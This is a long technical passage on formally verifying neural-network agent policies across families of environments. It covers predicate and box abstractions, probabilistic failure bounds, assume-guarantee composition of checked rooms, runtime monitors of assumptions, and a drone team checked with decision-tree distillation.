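Suppose the first abstraction records only whether p is 0 and whether c is 0. The abstract state in which neither is 0 includes the case p = 1 and c = 5, so the abstract agent can reach the ledge with 4 steps still on its count and fall. This counterexample is spurious. If we give the value 1 its own abstract states, the same failure appears from p = 2 and c = 5 and takes one more step, so we have to separate 2, then 3, and so on. This process ends for a corridor of fixed length, at the latest when every state is separate, which is the ordinary exhaustive check, but it never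 ends for the family of all lengths. Grouping states by whether p = c would finish the proof at once, because this condition is an inductive invariant, but splitting off one value at a time never produces that grouping.

Better splitting rules can solve this example but not every example. Apt and Kozen proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every family, so no refinement method can always end with either a proof or a real failure.

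### Proving what the network does in a whole group

When the policy is a neural network, we can leave a step out of the abstract model only if we prove that the network never chooses an action leading to that step from any real state in the group. This proof requires analyzing the network over regions of inputs, and an earlier section described how much computation that takes.

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) groups states by predicates, which are conditions such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. States that satisfy the same predicates belong to the same abstract state, so m predicates produce at most 2ᵐ abstract states. For each possible step between abstract states, a solver looks for a real state in the first from which the network's chosen action leads to a real state in the second. The solver receives the network as constraints,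 one per neuron, and a further constraint that the action being checked has the highest score.

A general-purpose solver was far too slow for this. Vinzent and colleagues had more success with Marabou, a solver specialized in neural networks, which they could use by first allowing whole-number variables to take fractional values. If there is no solution even then, the abstract step is impossible. If Marabou finds a solution with x = 2.5, the method tries again separately with x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3, until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out.

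The method was tested on four planning tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer, and limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. In one task, the agent rearranges stacks of blocks and must not leave too many on the table. Moves can fail, and each failure raises the cost of moving that block. The method proved the agent safe from every starting state once the predicates described everything except these costs, so that each abstract state covered every combination of costs in the allowed range. With six blocks, the network took the costs as inputs, so the proof had to cover its behaviour for all of those combinations. An ordinary exhaustive check ran out of memory on the same tasks.

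The method proved safety for 4,839 of 4,900 abstract starting states on a sliding-tile puzzle. On Racetrack, it proved nothing until the predicates separated every state from every other, which made it a slower form of exhaustive checking. An ordinary exhaustive check took less than a second.

Coarser abstractions weren't always faster to build. In a task where a truck carries packages over a bridge, the models with few predicates took especially long because the solver had to analyse the network over larger regions. Checking the environment with a fixed policy was sometimes faster than checking the environment alone, because the agent reached fewer abstract states.

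The range of costs is the closest thing to an environment family in these experiments. Each model has a fixed number of blocks, and Vinzent and colleagues trained separate networks for six and eight blocks. Their proofs about the six-block network don't apply to the eight-block one. They also chose the predicates by hand and left automatic refinement to future work.

### Bounding the probability of failure

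For environments with continuous positions and speeds, an abstract state can be a box with a range of values for each variable. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) used boxes to check networks that balance a pendulum, or a pole on a moving cart, when each action has a 20% chance of happening twice by mistake. For each box and action, the algorithm computes bounds on the network's output. If the bounds show that the network always or never takes the action in that box, the algorithm doesn't need to split the box for that action. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the check on each half.

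The result is an MDP whose open choices represent which part of a box the agent is in. Its highest failure probability is an upper bound on the failure probability from every real state in the starting box. The largest pendulum model had about 160,000 abstract states before any refinement, and checking it took roughly 50 minutes. The largest cart-pole model had about 75,000 and took roughly 30 minutes. Both checks covered seven time steps.

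In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) extended the method to policies that choose actions at random. Such a policy might brake with probability 0.6 in one corner of a box and 0.8 in another. They therefore use an interval MDP, which gives each transition a range of probabilities. If a range is too wide, the algorithm splits the box.

We can prove that this gives an upper bound by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, a real state can only have failed if its box counts as failed. With more steps left, the network's real probabilities lie within the ranges, and each real next state lies in the matching next box, whose bound is already valid for one step fewer. The checker takes the largest result that the ranges allow, so its bound can't be lower than the real probability of failure.

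The bounds varied greatly with how the abstract model was built. Here, "reuse" means the algorithm replaced a new abstract state with an earlier, larger one that contained it.

| Task | Steps | Shape | Widest range allowed | Reuse | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 |
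| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | No | 0.057 | 69 |

All the bounds for a task hold at once, so the cruise control policy's failure probability over seven steps is at most 3.1%. The 62% bound reflects a coarse model and is not evidence that the policy is dangerous. Each bound also covers infinitely many starting states, which an exhaustive check of individual states couldn't do. For cruise control, these states include every gap to the car in front between 3 and 10 metres and every speed between 26 and 32 metres per second.

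The short horizons are a serious limitation. They are typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. A policy that is safe for seven steps may still end up in a position it can't recover from, as the Pac-Man tree often did after five steps.

### The cart-pole study

In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) avoided having to analyze the network over regions by changing its inputs. They divided the range of each variable into small intervals, which split the state space into boxes, and gave the network the ends of the current intervals instead of the exact values. The network then takes the same action everywhere in a box, so a single evaluation gives the action for the whole box, however large the network is. On four control tasks, networks trained this way eventually did about as well as ordinary ones.

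The motion still introduces error. In the paper's example, a car starts with its position between 0 and 0.2 and its speed between 0 and 0.02. After one step, its position is between 0.11 and 0.39 and its speed is between 0.015 and 0.025. These ranges form a rectangle that overlaps four boxes. The boxes' combined area is nearly six times the rectangle's, and the model has to treat all of it as reachable at the next step.

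The method worked well on environments with two variables. It proved in two seconds, using about 1,100 abstract states, that a pendulum's angle stays within 90 degrees. For a car that has to rock its way up a hill, it proved in about 20 minutes, using 1.3 million abstract states, that every run reaches the top. The main check of the cart-pole, which has four variables, stopped at a preset limit of ten million abstract states after more than four hours. A check of four cars driving in a line, which has seven variables, reached the same limit after about six hours. Neither check had found a violation, but because neither finished, they didn't prove that there were none. Abstraction made the number of states finite, but that number can still multiply as variables are added, and each additional car would add two.

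Jin and colleagues returned to the cart-pole with four sets of interval widths and a limit of one million abstract states. The cart had to stay within 2.4 units of the centre, and the pole within 12 degrees (π/15 radians) of upright. They then relaxed the pole's limit to about 12.6 degrees (0.22 radians).

| Interval widths (cart position, cart speed, pole angle, pole speed) | Abstract states | 12 degrees | 12.6 degrees |
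|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | 450,000 | Violation | Violation |
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | 510,000 | Violation | Proved |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.01 | 350,000 | Violation | Proved |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 1,000,000 | Unfinished | Unfinished |

The violations may be spurious, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. The relaxed limit allows the pole's angle about ten extra intervals, which was enough to absorb the error in two of the models. With the finest intervals, the search reached its limit of a million states for both versions of the property. Each row also belongs to a different network, because the intervals are part of the training, so the rows don't show a proof steadily improving for one controller.

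Relaxing a property is legitimate if the weaker version is still good enough. But nobody has proved that these controllers keep the pole within 12 degrees, and the proofs for 12.6 degrees would be of no use for a real system that failed at 12.

### Where these methods stand now

More recent work has made the analysis of networks more flexible, but greater precision still requires more computation. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes how systems with a neural controller can in principle be checked exactly, but limits on computing often lead researchers to use sound but incomplete methods.

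These methods replace each neuron with a simpler approximation. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, z), where z can be anywhere between −1 and 1. A common relaxation allows any output that is at least 0, at least z, and at most (z + 1)/2. When z is 0, the real output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.5. The solver can then use linear constraints instead of checking each neuron's on and off cases separately. This is much faster, but the approximation error accumulates over the layers of the network and the steps of a run. Bacci and Parker's 2020 method already used this relaxation within each box.

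Another approach is to allow verdicts other than "safe" and "unsafe". *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) lets the verifier report that an output is outside the safe set but within a wider set of tolerable outputs, which can give a useful answer with fewer refinements. The paper also proves that the problem is still NP-complete, and the number of refinements can grow exponentially in the worst case.

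In July 2026, Marzari and colleagues still described exact solvers as limited because the computation they need in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster computers and better relaxations should extend the horizons that Bacci and Parker reached, but they don't provide an abstract model that covers every environment size.

The zero-one agent of Kouvaros and colleagues, described in the section on cutoffs, comes closer to that because it represents any number of additional colony members in a model that contains a trained network. That network receives only its own agent's health. A network that received the health of every other member would need a separate proof for each colony size, unless its design guaranteed that it used only information kept in the abstract model.

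### Abstractions learned from data

All the abstract models described so far rest on a proof that they include every real step. Researchers who have only recordings of runs can instead group similar states and estimate the transition probabilities from the recordings. A model checker handles such a model in the same way, but the model can include steps that the agent never takes and omit steps that it does take. If steps are missing, the real system can fail even when the abstract model is safe.

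The errors also add up over time. Suppose that grouping the states introduces no error, and that in every abstract state, the estimated probability of moving into any set of next states is within ε of the true one. Then the estimated and true probabilities of reaching a bad state within k steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is never more than kε. This is because we can run the two models side by side and draw their next states so that, as long as they have agreed so far, they agree at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. They then agree for all k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ, and their outcomes can differ only in the remaining runs.

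The corridor example shows that the bound can't be improved in general. If the chance of falling is 0.1% per step, a recording of a thousand steps will contain no falls more than a third of the time. A model learned from such a recording includes no falls, so its error is 0.001 per step.

| Steps | Learned probability of falling | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 9.5% |
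| 1,000 | 0% | 63% |

An exhaustive check of the learned model would "prove" that the agent never falls in a corridor of any length. To be 95% confident that the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 1%, we would need about 300,000 recorded steps without a fall. Crossing a 1,000-cell corridor 300 times without a fall would take the same number of steps and support the same conclusion without an abstract model. The learned model helps only if the recordings can come from short corridors, and the data can't confirm the assumption this requires, that the hazard is the same in the long corridor's other cells.

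The bound is a worst case, and errors in states the agent rarely visits matter less. But it applies only if ε is known for every state the agent can reach, including those missing from the recordings.

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an abstract model can miss. Le and colleagues built the model by clustering states from recorded runs and estimating the transition probabilities, then checked it with Storm. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each of three tasks: two navigation problems, Maze and Navigation2, and a simulation of insulin dosing. They then searched for more violations, starting from the states with the highest estimated risk and moving towards situations that the recordings covered poorly. With a budget of 100 episodes, this search found 94 violations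 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2.

A repeat of the experiment on the navigation tasks used a shield that switches to a more cautious policy when the estimated risk is high. Storm no longer found any violations, but the search still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2.

Some of the violations in these counts may be false alarms, because the search records a violation when a learned estimate of risk exceeds a threshold. The search also deliberately alters states along the way, so some violations may start from states that the agent would never reach on its own. A violation that Storm finds in a learned model could be spurious as well, so it too needs to be reproduced in the real environment. Finding no violations for the shielded agents does not prove that they are safe, and Le and colleagues warn against reading the result that way.

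They also prove that their combined method misses an existing violation with probability at most δ, assuming that every unsafe run either appears in the abstract model or starts in a state the model marks as high-risk. This assumption plays the role of the simulation condition, and recordings alone can't establish it.

The choice of clusters also affected the results. When Le and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering method, Storm found two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other tasks. The k-means models also matched the agent less closely. In Maze, they preserved the policy's action in 36% of abstract states, compared with 51% for the original clusters. In the dosing task, the figures were 25% and 37%. In both tasks, only the less accurate k-means model passed the check.

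## Combining checks of parts into a guarantee for the whole

Researchers can split a large environment into parts, check each part separately, and derive a guarantee for the whole, instead of covering the environment with one abstract model. Premise 2 of the extension argument then describes the large environment as an assembly of small ones. The mathematics behind Premise 3 is well understood, and checking a handful of rooms can in principle give a guarantee for buildings of every size. With learned agents, the main difficulty is that a part may behave differently once it is connected to the others.

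### The assume-guarantee rule

Suppose a system consists of two parts, M₁ and M₂, and we want to prove that the whole has a safety property P. M₁ usually can't guarantee P in every possible environment. An assume-guarantee contract therefore states what M₁ guarantees if its surroundings meet an assumption A. The rule has two premises:

1. Any system that contains M₁ and satisfies A also has the property P.
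2. M₂ satisfies A, whatever it is connected to.

It follows that M₁ and M₂ together have the property P. Any run of the combined system satisfies A by the second premise, since M₂ takes part in it. The run then also satisfies P by the first premise.

The rule can save a lot of computation. If two parts have 10,000 states each, the combined system can have 100 million. The rule replaces the check of the combined system with two checks, each of which combines one part with the assumption. If the assumption has ten states, each check covers at most 100,000 states.

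### Circular assumptions

Under the second premise, M₂ can't rely on M₁, but in practice each part often depends on the other. Suppose two robots drive side by side, and each instantly matches the other's speed. Each robot then satisfies a contract that says it stays below the speed limit if the other does. But both can still drive at twice the limit, because each contract's assumption is then false and neither contract is broken.

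A delay solves this problem. Suppose both robots start below the speed limit, and each copies the other's speed from one step earlier. If both are below the limit at one step, both are below it at the next, so by induction they never exceed it. Circular contracts are therefore sound for safety properties if each part's guarantee for the next step depends only on what the others have done so far.

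A delay doesn't help with guarantees that something will eventually happen. If two robots each wait at a doorway until the other has gone through, both wait forever. This is true even though each robot is guaranteed to get through if the other does.

### Finding assumptions automatically

The assumption must be strong enough for M₁ to guarantee the property but weak enough for M₂ to satisfy. An algorithm can find the weakest assumption that is strong enough, and M₂ satisfies it exactly when the combined system is safe. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to an experimental system that steers a plane along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet takes in a camera image and estimates the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a controller uses these estimates to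 choose a steering command. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

Here M₁ is the controller and the plane's motion, and M₂ is the camera and the network. In the coarsest version of the model, the plane is on the left, in the centre or on the right, and it points left, straight ahead or right. This gives nine possible estimates. The algorithm works as follows:

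1. Allow any estimate at any time, however wrong, and find every way in which the plane could then break a limit.
2. Work backwards from these violations and mark every state from which a violation can follow before the next estimate. No network could prevent these violations.
3. If the assumption may refer only to the estimates, group together all the states that the same sequence of estimates could lead to. Mark the whole group if any of its states is marked.
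4. Forbid the estimates that lead to a marked state or group, and allow all others.

For example, if the plane is on the right and points right, only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates: the correct one, "in the centre, pointing right", and "on the right, pointing straight ahead". The assumption therefore allows these three estimates, two of which are wrong, and rules out the other six.

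The assumptions that concerned only estimates were much smaller than M₁. In the coarsest model, the assumption had 7 states and M₁ had 99. With 101 intervals for the distance, the assumption had 301 states and M₁ had 92,709, and the algorithm took 82 seconds.

This establishes the first premise. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider the second infeasible to prove, because the network is too complex and nobody can precisely model the camera and the conditions around it. Their analysis therefore gives a precise requirement for TaxiNet without proving that TaxiNet meets it.

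### A building made of checked rooms

Suppose an agent has to cross a building of 100 rooms in a row. Each room is a ten-by-ten grid with two moving hazards, which never leave their room or enter its doors. The agent has 10,000 possible positions and each of the 200 hazards has up to 100, so the building has up to 10⁴⁰⁴ states. A single room has at most a million states. At a million states a second, checking all 100 rooms separately would take less than two minutes, and if the rooms are identical, one check is enough.

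Each door is two cells wide. A room's contract might be that if the agent enters through the upper cell of the west door, it reaches the east door without a collision, wherever the hazards are in the room. This isn't enough to combine the rooms, because the agent might leave one room through the lower cell and so enter the next through a cell that its check didn't cover. Either each room must also guarantee that the agent leaves through the upper cell, or each check must cover entry through either cell. The assumptions aren't circular, because the agent always leaves one room before it enters the next.

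If the agent is certain to get through each room and always leaves it in a state that meets the next room's entry condition, it can cross a row of any length. If there are six kinds of room, and the agent's state on leaving any kind meets the entry condition of every kind, six checks cover every building made from them. Like a cutoff, this method covers infinitely many environments with a few small checks.

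If the agent is only likely to cross each room, the combined guarantee weakens with every room added. Suppose the agent crosses each room with probability at least 99% from every permitted entry state, whatever happened before. The bounds multiply, as they did for the cells of the corridor, so the agent crosses a hundred rooms with probability at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 36.6%.

| Success in each room | 10 rooms | 100 rooms | 1,000 rooms |
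|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

We can use the union bound to set a failure limit for each room. The probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so if the agent may fail on at most 1% of its trips through 100 rooms, it is enough for each room to have a failure probability of at most 0.01%.

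The union bound, unlike multiplication, remains valid when a room's success rate depends on what happened in earlier rooms. Suppose the agent's battery will run out in one of the 100 rooms, with each room equally likely. Each room considered alone has a 99% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives a 36.6% chance that a trip succeeds, but every trip fails, because an agent that reaches the last room is certain to run out of power there. The union bound adds the 1% failure rates and correctly allows a failure probability of up to 100%. Multiplication would be valid only if the entry condition included the battery's charge.

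### Proving or testing the rooms

Checking a building room by room can take a surprising amount of testing if people test the rooms instead of proving the contracts. About 300 runs through the whole building without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails in at most 1% of trips. At about 100 room crossings per run, those runs include about 30,000 crossings.

To reach the same conclusion by testing 100 different rooms separately, we would have to show that each room's failure probability is at most 0.01%. Any of these 100 conclusions could be wrong, so we also have to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them. Each room then needs about 76,000 crossings without a failure, or 7.6 million in total. If the rooms are identical, about 30,000 crossings of one room are enough, which is no fewer than testing the building directly would take.

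Splitting is therefore most useful when the rooms are small enough to check exhaustively. It can also help if the same rooms appear in many buildings, or if the whole building has no simulator yet.

### A room with no checked counterpart

If one room has no check, the only proven lower bound for a route through it is 0, even if the other 99 rooms are perfectly safe. The same is true if the agent enters a checked room through a door that the check didn't cover. A room that resembles a checked one also needs its own check, unless a cutoff or an abstract model covers both.

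A planner can avoid the room if the map offers another route. If it doesn't, the agent can stop at the door, or people can test the room and accept a confidence level for that part of the route. In any case, the agent or its planner has to detect that the room is new, or it will rely on a contract that doesn't apply.

### Learning to cross a labyrinth

Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, trained agents for this kind of plan. They divide a task, such as crossing a labyrinth, among subsystems. Each subsystem has a neural network policy, a time limit, and sets of entry and exit states. From every entry state, it must reach an exit state within the time limit with at least a stated probability. For any other subsystem, either all of these exit states must be entry states or none may be, so that the agent has the same choice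 of next subsystem whichever exit state it reaches.

A small high-level model represents the labyrinth. Its states are the points where one subsystem hands over to another, and its actions are the subsystems. If a subsystem's requirement is 97%, choosing it in the model leads to the next handover with probability 97% and to permanent failure otherwise. Neary and colleagues proved that if every subsystem meets its requirement, the real agent succeeds at least as often as it does in the model. The proof multiplies the bounds along each route, as in the row of rooms, and adds the results for all the routes the plan might take.

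An algorithm sets the requirements during training:

1. Find the lowest total requirements for which some plan reaches the goal with the desired probability.
2. Train the subsystem that is furthest below its requirement.
3. Estimate its success rate from 300 runs that begin in randomly chosen entry states.
4. Calculate the requirements again, but never demand less of a subsystem than it has already achieved. If a subsystem has used up its training budget, don't demand more than it has achieved either.
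5. Repeat until a plan reaches the desired probability or no possible requirements would be enough.

In the main experiment, the agent had to reach the goal with probability at least 95%. Twelve subsystems were available, some rooms contained deadly lava, and each action had a 10% chance of turning into a different one. The algorithm first chose the shortest route, which used four subsystems and led past the lava. The subsystem for the upper lava room needed a success rate of about 97% but had reached only 88% when its training budget ran out. The algorithm then switched to a longer route that avoided the lava and used five subsystems. Each needed a success rate of about 99%, since 0.99⁵ is just over 95%. After more training, the predicted success rate exceeded 95%. The success rates Neary and colleagues measured for the whole agent closely matched the predictions.

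The algorithm changed the route in the same way when the agent could see only an image of its surroundings, and again in a physics simulation where the agent had to roll a ball through the labyrinth.

A further experiment used four labyrinths assembled from the same six rooms. The first three provided every subsystem needed for the fourth, so before the agent had taken a step in the fourth, the algorithm could predict that it would meet the 95% requirement there. In this experiment, the networks received the agent's position relative to the entrance of the current room, so a room produced the same inputs wherever it was in the labyrinth. This removes one of the main reasons to doubt Premise 4.

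The subsystems' success rates are estimates, so these predictions aren't proofs. The theorem requires each success rate to hold from every entry state, but runs from random entry states estimate only the average rate across them. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are rough, particularly in the ball simulation, where each subsystem has infinitely many entry states.

Even for estimating the average success rate, 300 runs leave considerable uncertainty. If a subsystem succeeds in 297 of them, its observed success rate is 99%, but the Clopper-Pearson lower bound at 95% confidence is only about 97.4%. Five subsystems at 97.4% would give an overall success rate of 88%. The whole labyrinth has only 1,600 states in the grid version, so an exhaustive check could have replaced the estimates there and also found the worst entry state for each subsystem.

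### Learned models of rooms

In many buildings, people know the layout but can't write down a model of what happens in each room. A warehouse robot, for example, may have to avoid forklifts, workers and other robots. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this situation. For each direction in which the agent might leave a room, the method trains a policy and a latent model, which is a small abstract model learned from simulated experience. A planner then uses the map and the latent models to choose the agent's exit from each room. The planner has to remember which door the agent came in by, because the best exit can depend on this.

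The guarantees are "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, an estimate is off by no more than ε. Delgrange and colleagues begin with a loss, L, that measures how badly the latent model predicts the next step. For each state and action, the error is the largest difference between the real and predicted probabilities of entering any set of abstract states. L is the average of this error over the states and actions that occur under the policy, and it lies between 0 and 1. About 15,000 simulated steps are enough for an upper estimate of L with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

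The next step is to bound the error in the predicted chance of success. The method gives less weight to late successes, so a success after j steps counts as γʲ, where γ is slightly less than 1. The real and predicted values then differ by at most L × (average episode length) / (1 − γ).

Another theorem extends this to the whole building, where an agent may encounter different states than it did in training. For example, a robot trained from random positions in a room will see different situations if it always enters through a door. The theorem therefore adds a second loss for errors in predicting the agent's situation when it enters a room. It also assumes that training in each room covered every state the agent will keep visiting there in the assembled building. Under these conditions, reducing the losses in the separate rooms also reduces the error for the whole building.

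The losses in the experiments were far too large for the first bound to be informative. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the loss by 100. The estimated upper bounds on L were between 0.32 and 0.78. Even with the smallest of these and episodes of a single step, the error bound would be 32, for a value that can't exceed 1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 for episodes of 100 steps, L would have to be no more than 0.00001. Estimating such a loss with an ε of the same size would take about 15 billion simulated steps.

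The experiments are therefore better evidence than the numerical guarantees. In one set, the agent crossed a grid world with adversaries that patrolled or chased it, and in the other, it played the video game Doom from screen images. The predicted and measured values in the table give less weight to late successes, so they are lower than the ordinary success rates.

| Environment | Rooms | Adversaries | Lives | Success rate | Predicted value | Measured value |
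|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 9 | 11 | 1 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid | 9 | 11 | 3 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid | 25 | 23 | 3 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 25 | 23 | 5 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 49 | 47 | 7 | 2.7% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom | 8 | 8 | – | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom | 8 | 14 | – | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom | 8 | 20 | – | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The low-level policies and latent models stayed the same as the environments grew. This worked reasonably well up to 25 rooms, while a standard learning method struggled even with 9. But the agent almost always failed with 49 rooms. The number of rooms, adversaries and lives all changed together, so the results don't show which caused the failures.

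The predictions were close to the measured values in Doom but too high in every case in the grid world. With nine rooms and three lives, the prediction was more than 40 times the measured value.

### Combining proofs, assumptions and tests

The parts can also be components of a single agent, as with the taxiing plane. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines different kinds of evidence about such components. If one component fulfils its contract with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, then by the union bound both do so with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. The tool multiplies the confidence levels, which assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent.

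One example is an automatic emergency brake that measures the distance to the car in front with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The median of three numbers always lies between any two of them, so if the radar and the laser are both accurate to within a metre, the median is too, however wrong the camera is. The camera can therefore use a learned component that has no guarantee, as long as the other two sensors are accurate.

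Vin and colleagues assumed that the radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough and that the laser is accurate in clear weather. Both conditions held in 35% of the simulated scenes. For these scenes, a formal proof about the median showed that the measured distance is accurate, so the tool could spend all its testing time on the other 65%. They also proved that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short, but they assumed that full braking slows the car enough with a probability of at least 99%.

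After eight hours of testing, the combined evidence showed that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a bound of 91.55%. In a second example, a drone had to fly along a wall in wind, and the bounds were 99.81% and 99.61%, respectively. The two methods had the same confidence level in each example.

The higher bounds hold only if the assumed sensor guarantees are true. In the braking example, Vin and colleagues used a simulated camera that outputs the true distance plus a small random error, rather than a trained camera network. The results apply to the simulated systems, and the difference between simulation and reality remains for future work.

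### What can change when the parts are connected

Different rooms may use the same network. Delgrange and colleagues trained only four policies, one for each direction, and used them in every room. The checks remain valid while the network stays fixed, because they depend only on its outputs. The union bound also holds when one weakness affects several rooms at once. But training the shared network further to improve one room may change its outputs in all the others, so every room needs a new check. The labyrinth subsystems had separate networks, so training one left the others unchanged.

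An agent's memory can also carry over from one room to the next. The agent from an earlier section has an eight-bit step counter, and when the counter wraps around from 255 to 0, the agent steps sideways and falls. Suppose each room is ten cells long and each room's check starts with the counter at 1. Every room passes, but in the full building the counter keeps running between rooms, and the agent falls in the 26th. The proof by Neary and colleagues avoids this problem by letting each policy use only what it has observed since its own subsystem took over. Designers can enforce this by erasing the agent's memory at every door. Otherwise, the entry condition must include the memory, and each room's check must cover every memory state that earlier rooms could have produced.

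The environment can carry information from room to room as well. In the grid world of Delgrange and colleagues, adversaries can move between rooms, and the agent's lives carry over. Their formal model predicts the agent's situation on entry only from the direction of entry. It therefore makes the same prediction for an agent with one life left and an adversary close behind it as for an agent with seven lives and no pursuer, if both enter from the same direction. This could explain some of the overly optimistic predictions, although the experiments didn't test it. Checks of drones in pairs, which the next section covers, can similarly miss effects that involve a third drone.

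Finally, a room's success rate in training may not hold once the rooms are joined. Suppose an agent always succeeds if it enters through the upper cell of a door, and succeeds 98% of the time if it enters through the lower one. If half of the training runs start in each cell, the average is 99%. But if the previous room's policy keeps close to the lower wall, the agent will always enter through the lower cell. If this happens in all 100 rooms, the agent crosses the building on only 13.3% of its trips, rather than the 36.6% implied by the average. Using the success rate from the worst entry state avoids this error, and an exhaustive check can calculate that rate.

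### Monitoring the assumptions

If nobody can prove an assumption in advance, a monitor can check it while the agent runs. In the building, it would check the entry condition at each door and stop the agent if the condition doesn't hold. The agent then enters a room only in situations that the room's check covered. The agent must also be able to stop safely. If a moving hazard can hit the agent while it waits, the waiting behaviour needs its own contract.

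The monitor must also be able to observe whatever the assumption refers to. The taxiing plane cannot directly measure its true position, which is why it needs TaxiNet. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore generated an assumption that refers only to TaxiNet's estimates. Using the model checker PRISM, they confirmed that the plane in their model never breaks a limit while the monitor enforces this assumption. The monitor can work without the true position because, in the model, the starting position and the commands so far fully determine where the plane is. A real plane in a crosswind could drift away from that calculated position without violating the assumption.

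Frequent interruptions are another drawback. Using error rates from 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that, for two versions of the network, the probability of violating the assumption at least once approached 1 as the run got longer. Similarly, a monitor that stops the agent in 1% of rooms would interrupt 63.4% of trips through a building of 100 rooms.

A monitor also can't detect violations of assumptions that nobody wrote down. For example, a monitor that checks only which door cell the agent enters through will let the agent continue even if an adversary is right behind it.

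## A drone team verified at three, five and seven agents

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) combines an abstract model with separate checks of parts to verify teams of simulated drones that had learned to communicate. In the model, the probability of a collision stays below the 1% limit with three, five and seven drones. But the model contains simplified copies of the drones' neural networks, and the only evidence that its results apply to the original networks comes from simulation.

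### How the check works

The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and have up to 200 steps to reach three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell. It can also send one of 128 messages to any drone within eight cells. A collision means that two drones are in the same cell. The check has four stages:

1. Describe each drone's situation with up to 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received.
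2. Record 100,000 of the networks' decisions, and fit decision trees that predict the action from the features. This kind of copying is known as distillation.
3. Translate the trees into a model for PRISM. If the network's action varies among the situations that end at the same leaf of a tree, the modelled drone sometimes takes a random other action there.
4. Compute the collision probability for each pair of drones and add up the results. The other drones appear in a pair's model only as random processes, with probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes.

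If the pairwise collision probabilities are correct, their sum is no lower than the probability of at least one collision in the team, by the union bound.

| Drones | Pairs | Tree agrees with network | Collision probability, summed over pairs | Comparison | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 98.2% | 0.12% | 0.10% (joint check) | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 97.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% (simulation) | 52 minutes |
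| 7 | 21 | 96.8% | 0.41% | 0.38% (simulation) | 3 hours 46 minutes |

The five-drone model satisfied 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. It failed on capturing all three targets in time (43.8%, with 50% required) and on dividing up roles (68.8%, with 75% required).

Farooq and Iqbal attribute the 1% limit to a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. But the FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) is non-binding advice to pilots and gives no such probability. The limit is also fairly loose. Even a team with a 0.3% collision risk per episode has a 26% chance of at least one collision in a hundred episodes.

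In the extension argument, the small environment is a pair of drones and the large one is the team. Premise 1 is the check of each pair. Premise 2 is true by definition because every collision involves a pair. The union bound establishes Premise 3. Premise 4 requires the networks to act like the trees and the other drones to behave as estimated.

### From the trees to the networks

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama had already copied networks into decision trees for verification in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), and *MAVIPER* (2022) extended their method to several agents. Bastani and colleagues used the tree itself as the policy, so their proof that a tree never loses a simplified version of Pong covered the agent that played. Farooq and Iqbal verify the trees but leave the networks in control.

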